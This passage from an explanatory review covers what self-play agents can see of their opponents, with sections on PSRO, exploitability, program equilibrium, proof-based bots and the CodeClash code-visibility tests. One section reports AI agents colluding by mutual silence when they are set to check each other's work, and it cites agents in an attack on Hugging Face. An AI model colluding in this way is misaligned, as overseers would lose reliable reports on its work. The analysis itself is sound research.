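# What AI agents should see of their opponents in self-play training

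## What can an agent observe about its opponent in self-play?

Self-play trains an agent against itself, its own past versions, or rivals that train alongside it. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites examples from Arthur Samuel's work in 1959 to the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. Self-play is attractive because the opponents improve as the agent does, so training stays hard enough for the agent to keep learning without anyone designing a series of lessons.

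Designers of self-play training must decide how much each agent can see of its opponent. An agent might see only the final score, or it might also see a full record of the match, the opponent's program, or the reasoning behind the opponent's moves. For most of the history of self-play, designers had few options because the agents were neural networks that could not read one another. Language models that write game-playing programs have given them more.

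### Two kinds of learner

A neural network can play a board game by taking a position as input and returning a probability for each legal move. In self-play, two copies of the network play each other. A reinforcement learning algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's numerical weights, making moves that tended to lead to wins more likely and those that tended to lead to losses less likely. The updated network plays again, against itself or a stored older copy, and after a very large number of games it may play well. The network never receives its opponent's weights as input, even when the opponent is an exact copy, so it can learn about its opponent only from the games.

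A language model can instead improve an agent by rewriting its program between matches. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) does this in a chase game called Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer with a wide turning circle hunts a slower evader that can turn freely. The language model receives the current pursuer and evader programs and the result of a contest between them, and writes a new evader. It then does the same for the pursuer, and the cycle repeats. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. The programs can be as simple as "go left in all states" or can contain a learning algorithm. Language models wrote programs of this sort before anyone used them in self-play, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) lists examples from robot control, gridworlds and repeated social dilemmas.

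The difference matters here because a program is text, so one language model can read what another has written. A designer can therefore choose whether to show an agent its opponent's strategy.

### Policies, best responses and exploitability

A policy maps what an agent observes to what it does, usually by giving a probability for each possible action. A code policy is a policy written as a program. We write u(π, π′) for the average score of policy π against policy π′. Most of this literature is about two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so u(π′, π) = −u(π, π′).

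The stored set of policies from which a learner's opponents come is the population. A mixture σ assigns a probability to each member of it. The best response to σ is the policy with the highest average score when the opponent is picked at random according to those probabilities:

BR(σ) = the policy π that maximises u(π, σ).

Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from being safe. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the amount each player would gain by switching to a best response while the other player's strategy stayed fixed, averaged over the two players. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the game is symmetric and both players use the same mixture of strategies, exploitability is the amount a best response wins against that mixture.

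In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth one point, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins every time. Playing rock and paper half the time each lowers it to 1/2, and playing each throw a third of the time lowers it to 0. Zhang and colleagues also measure the exploitability of a whole population, which is the lowest that any mixture of its stored policies can reach. For a population that holds only rock and paper, this is 1/3, reached by playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds.

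In a large game nobody can compute the true best response to an agent, so researchers use substitutes. For repeated rock-paper-scissors, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's worst result against 43 hand-written competition programs. A good score means that none of those programs beats the agent badly, but an opponent built to exploit the agent still might.

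### The loop of policy-space response oracles

Much of the work on what agents should see builds on a training loop called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. An "oracle" here is whatever procedure produces the best response. The loop starts from a small population, often a single random policy, and runs as follows.

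1. Build the payoff table. The stored policies play one another, and the table records the average score of each pairing.
2. Solve the table for a mixture of opponents, typically its Nash equilibrium. With two players and a zero-sum game this is a linear program, as *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) sets out.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture, as near to a best response as the method can get, and add it to the population.
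4. Fill in the missing entries of the table and repeat.

The stored opponents stay fixed while the new policy trains, so training it is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) calls the phases complete, solve and expand.

Suppose the loop begins with rock alone. The best response is paper, which joins the population. In the table of rock and paper, paper never loses, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper. The best response to paper is scissors, which joins next. With all three in the table, the equilibrium plays each one third of the time. No policy scores above zero against that mix, so the loop adds no more policies.

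At the middle step of this run, the solution puts all weight on paper, which has an exploitability of 1, although a mixture of the same two policies could have reached 1/3. The solution did not account for scissors because the table had no entry for it. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any rule that chooses the mixture from the table alone, and for any given game size, there is a game in which the loop either misses the equilibrium or has to add every pure strategy before finding it. This is a worst-case result, and Lanctot and colleagues point to evidence that in many games an equilibrium needs only a small part of the available strategies.

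The mixture also determines which opponents the learner meets. If all the weight is on the newest stored policy, PSRO becomes iterated best response, where each policy is trained only against its predecessor. Equal weights on all stored policies give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give the older double oracle algorithm.

In the 2017 version, the learner is a neural network whose only information about its opponents is the moves they make in a game. Hennes and colleagues keep the same loop but replace the network with a language model that writes code. The model's prompt can include the stored opponents' source code, which gives the learner different information about them and leaves the rest of the cycle unchanged.

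### What a designer can show, and when

The information falls under three headings: code, outcomes and reasoning.

A designer can show an agent all or part of its opponent's source code. Hennes and colleagues sometimes include only the code of the opponents with the most weight in the mixture, and sometimes replace the code with a prose summary generated by another language model call.

The information an agent gets about outcomes ranges from a single score to a complete record of play. In the simplest form of Foundation-Model Self-Play, the model gets only a score. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) varies the feedback given to a model that is revising its own program, starting with the average return per agent and adding measures of how the group as a whole fared. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detail. In this tournament, language models each edit a codebase,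 the codebases compete, and every player receives the results and logs, which can run to gigabytes. Logs this detailed reveal much of the opponent's policy, but not how the opponent would act in situations that never came up.

Reasoning is the text in which a model works out what to do. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which an attacker writes prompts meant to draw a harmful answer or a needless refusal from a defender. Each role first writes its thoughts in a private block, and the other sees only its final answer. Code can also contain reasoning. Hennes and colleagues' prompts can include instructions to write detailed comments and an opening note on the intended strategy, so anyone who receives the program also receives its stated reasons. An experiment that shows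 commented source to one group and nothing to another therefore varies access to both the code and the stated reasons. The comments may also be wrong about what the program does.

The timing of disclosure also matters. Play-time observation is what an agent sees of its opponent during a match. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, where a match lasts 1,000 throws, a program written by a language model can look for patterns in the opponent's earlier throws and adapt, even though the model has already finished writing it. Revision-time observation is what the learner sees between matches, when it improves its policy.

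How an agent can use its opponent's source code depends on when it receives the code. A program that received the code during play could, in principle, run it to find the opponent's next move before choosing its own. The theory of program equilibrium studies this situation. A model that reads the code between matches can only write a program in response to the one it has read, which the opponent may have replaced by the time they meet.

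Disclosure can also be one-sided, where only one side sees the other's code or reasoning, or mutual, where both do. Yang and colleagues normally hide the codebases from the players, but in one test they gave each player a read-only copy of the other's code from the previous round. This is mutual disclosure at revision time with a delay of one round. The match results alone are hard to interpret because each side gains from reading and loses from being read, and in a zero-sum game the average score of the two sides is fixed whatever they see. To measure the effect of reading alone, an experimenter has to give the code to only one side or test both sides against outside opponents.

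The four systems make quite different choices, here in their standard form:

| System | Opponent's code | Outcomes | Opponent's reasoning | Seen during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Model Self-Play, Dharna and colleagues | Current program of the other side | One score | Only what the program text contains | In Car Tag, the opponent's movements |
| CodeClash, Yang and colleagues | Hidden | Results and full logs | Hidden | Whatever the arena passes to each program |
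| Code-Space Response Oracles, Hennes and colleagues | Source or prose summary of stored opponents | Average score against the mixture, if the model refines its draft | Comments, if the source has them | Earlier moves in the repeated game |
| Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues | No program; one network plays both roles | A reward for each role | Hidden from opponent and judge | Defender sees the attacker's prompt |

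### Hidden cards and asymmetric self-play

Hiding an opponent's policy is different from hiding part of the game. In Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with a six-card deck, each player holds a private card and one further card is public. The rules hide the private card from the opponent, so revealing it would change the game. Lanctot and colleagues use a laser-tag game that also limits what an agent sees, to 17 squares ahead, 10 to each side and 2 behind. Neither restriction determines what a player knows about how the opponent plays. A language model could read a poker program's full source code and write a program to play against it, but the new program would still have to bet without seeing the opponent's card. Chess is the reverse case, since a player sees every piece but doesn't know the opponent's plans.

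The term "asymmetric self-play" causes a second confusion. It refers to training in which one role sets tasks and the other tries to solve them, but it sounds like one-sided disclosure. In Bailey and colleagues' system, a Conjecturer writes mathematical problems and a Solver tries to prove them in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks the proofs. The Conjecturer gets the highest reward for well-formed problems that the Solver can solve only occasionally, and no reward for problems that the Solver never solves. The two are closer to teacher and pupil than to opponents. Car Tag is also asymmetric, but in that its players have different abilities, and one side still wins at the other's expense.

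### One network in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. The defender's prompt excludes the attacker's private reasoning, so during a match the defender can respond only to the attack as written. But after the match, the training algorithm scores both roles and uses both sets of rewards to update the same weights. Before the update, Liu and colleagues compare each output with others from the same role. They report that this step was critical for a single model to learn from two opposite reward signals.

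Keeping information out of the prompt therefore separates attacker and defender less than it appears to. The defender cannot read the plan behind the current attack, but it has been trained on rewards from thousands of earlier attacks that the same network devised. Running the same game with two networks that share nothing would be a natural way to test how much of that training carries over from one role to the other.

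Other systems keep the sides further apart. Lanctot and colleagues give each agent its own network and share no gradients, the quantities that determine how the weights change. Bailey and colleagues start the Conjecturer and the Solver from the same model and then update them separately. In Car Tag, one language model, GPT-4o, writes both the pursuers and the evaders, but its weights do not change during the run, so information passes between the sides only through the prompt. Still, a model that writes an evader without seeing the pursuer may predict fairly well what it would have written for the other side.

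## What is knowledge of the opponent's strategy worth in theory?

Game theory can measure how much a player gains by seeing the opponent's strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent can reduce that gain to zero with a well-chosen random strategy. In other games, this knowledge can help both players or hurt the player who has it.

### Reading a rock-paper-scissors program

Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. One player submits a program, and the opponent reads it before choosing what to throw. If the program is deterministic, the opponent can work out every throw in advance, and the program loses a point every round. This is true even if the program's rule is complicated. If it takes its throws from the digits of pi, anyone with the source code can compute the same digits, though the throws may look random to someone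 watching.

Now suppose the program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The opponent knows these probabilities but not the next throw. Each of the opponent's options then has the following average score:

| Opponent's throw | From rock (1/2) | From paper (1/4) | From scissors (1/4) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
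| Paper | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best reply is to play paper every time, which earns an average of 0.25 points a throw. Over a match of 1,000 throws, the length that Hennes and colleagues use, it earns 250 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 26.

An opponent who only watched the program play would soon do almost as well as one who read its code. After 100 throws, rock would have come up about 50 times and the other two about 25 times each, which is enough to identify paper as the best reply. Reading the code therefore adds only the points gained during those opening throws. Against the program that uses the digits of pi, reading the code gains a point a round, while watching gains practically nothing. The advantage of seeing the code over seeing a record of play depends on how hard it is to infer the program's rule from its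 play.

If the program plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, every reply has an average payoff of zero, so the opponent gains nothing from knowing the probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to distinguish two kinds of prediction. "Mixed-strategy simulation" gives the opponent the program's probabilities. "Pure-strategy simulation" gives the opponent the program's actual throw, so the opponent can win every game. Programs usually compute their random numbers from a starting number, called the seed. An opponent that can see both the code and the seed can therefore work out each throw and beat this program as easily as a deterministic one.

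The timing of the random choice also matters. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, a player picks at random between three programs, which always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. The overall probabilities are the same as before, but an opponent who reads the chosen program knows the throw. The same problem arises in policy-space response oracles, where an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors has an exploitability of zero only if the opponent doesn't know which of the three will play. A designer who decides to show "the opponent's code" therefore has to choose between showing the whole population with its weights and showing only the member picked for the match.

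### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved the general result in 1928. For any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies,

max over σ of min over τ of u(σ, τ) = min over τ of max over σ of u(σ, τ) = v,

where σ and τ are the two players' mixed strategies, u is the first player's average score and v is the value of the game. On the left, the first player discloses σ and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent discloses τ and the first player replies. Because the two sides are equal, it makes no difference who has to disclose, provided that both players choose their mixtures well.

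The theorem requires that players be allowed to randomise. If both players in rock-paper-scissors had to use a single fixed throw, the left side would be −1, the score for disclosing a throw first, and the right side would be +1, the score for replying to one. When they can randomise, both sides equal 0, so v is 0.

A player with an equilibrium strategy can therefore reveal its probabilities and still average at least v. A player with any other strategy averages less than v against an opponent who knows the strategy and responds optimally. In a symmetric game, where v is 0, this shortfall is the strategy's exploitability, which is 1/4 for the program that favours rock.

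That figure is what an opponent can win by reading the program and responding perfectly. The program may lose less or more than that from disclosure, depending on how the opponent played before. An opponent who already played paper every round would change nothing after reading the program, so disclosure would not affect the program's score. One who had always played scissors was losing 0.25 a round and would now win 0.25, so disclosure would lower the program's score by half a point a round.

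Playing the equilibrium fails to exploit weak opponents. The uniform program averages zero even against an opponent who always plays rock. To win more, a player has to play paper more often, and the more it does so, the more another player can exploit it. A learner that reads its opponents and writes best responses to them is therefore likely to produce programs that an opponent could exploit by reading them.

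### When information hurts the player who has it

In a zero-sum game, extra information never lowers the score that a player can guarantee, even if the opponent knows about it. This is not true of games in general, and the standard counterexample is chicken. Two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. Each prefers to drive straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. With 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst, the payoffs to Alice and Bob are:

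| | Bob swerves | Bob drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Alice drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Bob must submit a program, knowing that Alice will read it before she chooses. He submits one that always drives straight. Alice can then swerve for 2 or crash for 1, so she swerves and Bob gets 4. If she couldn't read his program, it couldn't influence her choice. If we treat the numbers as points, the ordinary game has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time and averages 2.5. Compared with that, Alice gets half a point less when she can read Bob's program, and Bob gets one and a half points more.

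Alice is worse off because Bob knows she will look and because he cannot change his program afterwards. If she read it in secret, his choice would stay the same and she could only gain. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (Brams, 1983) studies the extreme case of a player who can foresee the other's choice perfectly. There are 78 structurally distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including chicken, a rival who knows about the player's foresight can use it to get its own best outcome and leave the player with an inferior one. In two more, the rival still does better than the player but gets only its second-best outcome.

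Some games also leave both sides better off when one can read the other's strategy. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will either split the profit, for a gain of $20,000 each, or steal the loan. If Alice can't inspect the robot, she refuses, because stealing always pays Bob more. If she can pay a small fee to find out what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which she sometimes inspects and sometimes trusts blindly, Bob sometimes uses a robot that splits the profit, and both gain.

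The benefit disappears if the inspection reveals only probabilities. Bob can then submit a robot that is honest five times in six, which makes the expected gain from lending equal to the expected loss (20 × 5/6 = 100 × 1/6). Alice has nothing left to cover the inspection fee, so she stops inspecting and goes back to refusing the loan. This changes if Alice can also accept a safer loan that earns her $10,000 if the robot is honest and costs her $25,000 if it steals. She would switch to that loan if the robot's honesty fell below about 88 per cent, and Bob would earn less, so he has a reason to keep it above that level. Both players then profit when inspection is cheap.

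### Programs that read each other

In the examples so far, only one player reads the other's program. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies mutual disclosure during play. Each player submits a program, a computer gives each program the other's text, and the programs then output their actions. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) traces versions of the idea back to the 1980s.

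The leading example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Tennenholtz writes the payoffs as letters, and the following numbers fit his ordering:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects scores higher whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

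Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who switches to any other program causes the opponent's program to defect and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The rule is not circular, because comparing two texts does not require either program to predict what the other will do.

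Tennenholtz extends this to every finite game. A player's threat point is the lowest score to which the other players can hold them by cooperating. He proves that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when some choice of mixed strategies produces it and no player gets less than their threat point. As before, the programs play the agreed strategies if all the texts match and punish anyone whose text differs.

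This allows a wide range of outcomes. Each player's threat point in the table above is 1, so there is a program equilibrium in which the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates only a third of the time. The first player then gets 1 and the second about 4.3. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem shows which outcomes programs can sustain, but not which of them players will reach.

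In zero-sum games, which most of the self-play literature studies, letting programs read each other adds no new equilibrium payoffs. The threat points are v and −v, where v is the value of the game, and the two payoffs must add up to zero, so v and −v are the only possible equilibrium payoffs. This again depends on private randomness, which Tennenholtz's model provides because each program outputs probabilities and the computer draws the action afterwards.

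### From identical text to proof

The program that cooperates only with an exact copy is fragile. If two programs that would behave identically differ by an extra space or a renamed variable, both defect. The players therefore have to agree on the exact text in advance, which is hard for designers who have never met.

A more natural approach is for each program to simulate the other and see what it does. But if both do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation, which ends the chain. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that simulation-based programs like this one cannot reach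 every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they have access to shared random numbers.

A program can also look for a mathematical proof about what its opponent will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach. Its main example is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches all proofs up to a fixed length, cooperates if one shows that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proof system proves only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

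Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if their limit on proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy" had a short enough proof, DupocBot's search would find it and DupocBot would cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can carry out this argument, so by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, a short enough proof exists once the limit is sufficiently large, and both copies find it.

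DupocBot can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own, because it doesn't compare texts. For instance, it cooperates with a program that always cooperates and with one that searches for a proof of a different condition.

### A library of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues worked out how each pair of programs in a library of eight, including DupocBot, would play a prisoner's dilemma. A program scores 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The last two columns of the table below give each program's own score.

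| Program | Rule | Against a copy of itself | Against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | Always defect | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | Do what the opponent does against CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | Do the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot | 0 | −1 |
| OBot | Cooperate only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
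| EBot | Defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperate if it cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it | 2 | −1 |
| DupocBot | Defect unless there is a proof that the opponent cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| CupodBot | Cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent defects | 0 | −1 |

CupodBot does badly despite its more generous default. A symmetry argument explains why, and also settles an open problem about how CupodBot fares against DupocBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. The proof system treats the two actions alike, so making this swap in both programs in any match reverses both programs' actions. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate, so two copies of CupodBot defect. When DupocBot meets CupodBot, the swap turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates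 with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Arguments like this are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues formalised the theory in Lean. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, and Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs, checked every theorem. To trust the results, a human still has to check that the ten underlying definitions mean what they should. The proofs fully settle 34 of the library's 36 pairings, counting each program against itself.

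The exceptions are DupocBot's matches with DBot and EBot. DBot cooperates with DupocBot only because DupocBot fails to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. DupocBot could predict this only by proving, within its length limit, that its own search of the same length fails, and nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. The scores in the table are for the case where it doesn't. If it does, both pairs cooperate.

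The game in which each player chooses one of the eight programs, possibly at random, has three groups of equilibria. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, both always defect and get 0. The third is a single equilibrium in which each player randomizes among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, and both cooperate 11 times in 18.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player uses DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. DupocBot keeps defection from scoring higher than cooperation. Suppose a player uses CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot one third. DefectBot would score 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, for an average of 2, the same as cooperating. If the player used CooperateBot any more often in place of DupocBot, defecting would score higher.

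Simulations of replicator dynamics, in which a program's share grows when it scores above the population average, show which equilibrium a population might reach. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and in 955 of them CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside DupocBot. When the simulation assumed that the short proofs do exist, 959 of 1,000 populations reached full cooperation and the rest were still defecting when it stopped.

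### Limited transparency and collusion

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that have less than full access to an opponent's code. Each program instead receives a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with meets or exceeds a threshold called the caution parameter.

Transparency here is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 for no information to 1 for certainty. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.48 means the signal removes about 1.4 bits on average. One version of the signal tends to confuse programs that behave alike, and the other tends to confuse programs with similarly structured code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

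| Caution | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and a signal based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always end in defection, although in a few narrow ranges they cycle without settling. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. These sharp thresholds depend on the assumption about short proofs. Without it, cooperation appears and disappears at low transparency when caution is high.

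A theorem in the same work helps to explain the pattern. If each player can always replace their program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the pure equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, however much else the opponent can see. A cooperative program can punish defection only if the defection shows up in its signal. Test runs can miss defection, because a program can behave well on every test input and differently elsewhere. The same reasoning would apply to a comment or prose summary that stayed the same when the program's behaviour changed.

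Duclaux and colleagues define the "collusion" in their title as agents coordinating on an outcome that serves their own preferences but defeats the purpose of the procedure they are part of. Suppose two AI agents check each other's work. Each would gain by reporting the other's faults, but both would be better off if neither reported than if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperate" means keeping quiet. The cooperative equilibrium from Tennenholtz's example is a failure of oversight here, and greater transparency between the agents makes it easier to sustain. As motivation, Duclaux and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, some of which ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

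Agents can collude in this way only if there is an outcome they both prefer. This is impossible when rewards are strictly zero-sum, but becomes possible when the rewards allow both agents to do well at once.

### What training does not provide

These results assume that players make perfect use of what they read. In a large game no real opponent finds the exact best response, and a language model may also misunderstand the code it reads, so the loss from disclosure will usually be smaller than the theoretical maximum. DupocBot is even further from practice. Its search through all short proofs would take far too long to run, and Duclaux and colleagues established its behaviour by proving theorems about it. Heavy computation does not rule out program equilibrium in principle, however. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* reduces the players' payoffs according to how long their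 programs run and still obtains a theorem like Tennenholtz's.

The theory also assumes that the program an agent reads is the one it will play against, but in training the opponent may have changed its program since. Suppose an agent reads that its opponent always plays rock, so it plays paper. If the opponent still plays rock with probability q and otherwise plays scissors, the agent's average score is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. When q is below one half, this is worse than the average of 0 it would get by ignoring the program and playing at random. Commitment in chicken also requires a fixed program, because Alice has no reason to swerve if Bob can still change his mind.

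Program equilibrium depends on when players can see each other's code. Tennenholtz's programs read each other during the match, so a player who changes programs immediately meets a different response. In the version of CodeClash that shares code, language models read the opponent's program from the previous round and then write a new one. An agent that defects can therefore collect the higher payoff for a round before anyone reacts. Any cooperation between such agents would have to come from the prospect of future rounds, as in a repeated game.

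Finally, agents in training are rarely at equilibrium. Disclosure matters in a zero-sum game for this reason, since a player at equilibrium loses nothing when its strategy is revealed. The all-paper stage in the earlier run of policy-space response oracles is an example. The replicator simulations also start away from equilibrium, but they only change the shares of existing programs, while a language model can write new ones. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs to the library, one of which cooperates with everything except DupocBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100 to 97.5 per cent.

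## Does seeing the opponent's source code make an agent play better?

Two kinds of experiment address this question, and none of the experiments shows that source code helps more than a prose description or a record of results. In the first kind, competing language models can read each other's programs between matches. In the second, a single model writes programs to beat a stored population, and the experimenters vary the information about that population in its prompt. Only one experiment withheld all information about the opponents, and the programs became far easier to exploit. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make better use of what they read.

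### Competing with hidden codebases

CodeClash, the tournament run by Yang and colleagues, hides each model's codebase from its opponent by default. Each round starts with an edit phase, in which each model works on its own codebase through a command line for at most 30 turns. In the competition phase that follows, the arena checks that both programs run and then plays them against each other, usually 1,000 times. The program that wins more games wins the round. The arena copies the results and logs into both codebases before the next round.

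A model starts each edit phase with no memory of earlier rounds except the files it left for itself. It gets information about the opponent only from the logs, which vary greatly between arenas. In BattleSnake, where programs steer snakes around a grid, the log records the whole board at every turn. The poker logs include both players' private cards. In RoboCode, a tank game, the log contains only final scores, broken down into items such as survival and bullet damage. When the code is hidden, a BattleSnake player therefore has much more information about its opponent than a RoboCode player does.

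Yang and colleagues ran 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each with eight models. A model that lost a round rarely won the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of its rounds overall but fewer than a third of those that followed a loss. OpenAI's o3 won 65 per cent overall and 26 per cent after a loss. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15 per cent of the time, and every other model won less than 10 per cent of the time.

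Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models cannot rethink a failing strategy or adapt to an opponent. But the opponent is revising its program too, so a losing model that improves only as fast as its opponent will keep losing. Models also lose more often to strong opponents, which lowers the comeback rate however well the models adapt.

The way the models used their logs provides more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each model's commands and their output, and checked its judgements against human annotations of 100 runs. For every model except the two Claude Sonnets, the edits had no basis in the logs, tests or other output in more than 65 per cent of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported reasons for a loss in more than 17 per cent of rounds, and in 46 per cent of BattleSnake rounds, although the BattleSnake log shows everything that happened. Models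 often read the first few lines of one log file and inferred the cause of a defeat that came much later. A model that uses a full record of play this poorly may not do much better with source code.

### Opening the codebases

The transparency test changed one rule: before each edit phase, each player received a read-only copy of the opponent's code from the previous round. Yang and colleagues ran the test with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10 tournaments of 15 rounds for each pairing. They report the win rates with the code visible and the change from the default setting, so subtracting the change gives the win rates with the code hidden.

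| Model | Rounds won, code hidden | Rounds won, code visible | Change in points | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 53.2% | −1.8 | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 22.7% | −5.5 | 52.9% |

GPT-5 gained the most from seeing the opponent's code, although it read the least. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened the code in almost every round and did slightly worse than before it had access. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looked at the code less often in the middle of a tournament than near the start or end. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models are limited in how well they can analyse opponents, and that inspecting code often does not necessarily help.

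The reading rates are weak evidence about the value of reading, because the models chose when to read their opponents' code. A model might read more often when it is losing, which would make reading appear harmful. The three models also differ in many other ways. GPT-5 could have learned something useful in the few rounds when it did read the code, then kept it in its notes. A lack of turns probably doesn't explain why it read so rarely, since in the main experiments it typically stopped after about 15 of its 30 turns.

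The paper also gives two different games for this test. The main text names Core War, where programs try to crash one another in a shared memory, and the appendix names Halite, where programs compete for territory on a grid. The win rates fit Halite better. With hidden code, they follow the same order as the Halite Elo ratings, where GPT-5 has 1522, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 1408 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1186. In Core War, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is rated 1641 and GPT-5 is rated 1199, so Claude should win more than nine in ten tournaments between them.

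The arena matters because the paper's sample Core War log lists a competing program's instructions. If the tournament logs did the same, Core War players could already read each other's code under the default rule, and the test would have given them almost no new information.

### What the win rates can measure

Each of the three models plays the other two equally often, so without draws their win rates must add up to 150 per cent, and the changes in those rates must add up to zero. The published changes add up to +0.5, a small discrepancy that rounding alone can't explain. As with any mutual disclosure in a zero-sum game, the test can show which models gain relative to the others, but not whether any of them plays better.

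A weak player that can read a stronger player's source code could also copy it instead of looking for weaknesses, and would then win about half its games until the opponent improved. If the models had done this often, their win rates would have moved towards 50 per cent. Instead, the leader's win rate rose and the weakest model's fell, although the changes are too small to rule out some copying.

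In a separate test, Yang and colleagues did use one fixed outside opponent, which could show whether a program itself had improved, but they didn't show the model its opponent's code. They entered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against gigachad, the best open-source program on the leaderboard of RobotRumble, a game of robot teams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost all 150 rounds, including every one of their 37,500 games. An opponent this strong is poorly suited to measuring small gains, because a program could improve a good deal and still never win.

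### How much of the change could be chance?

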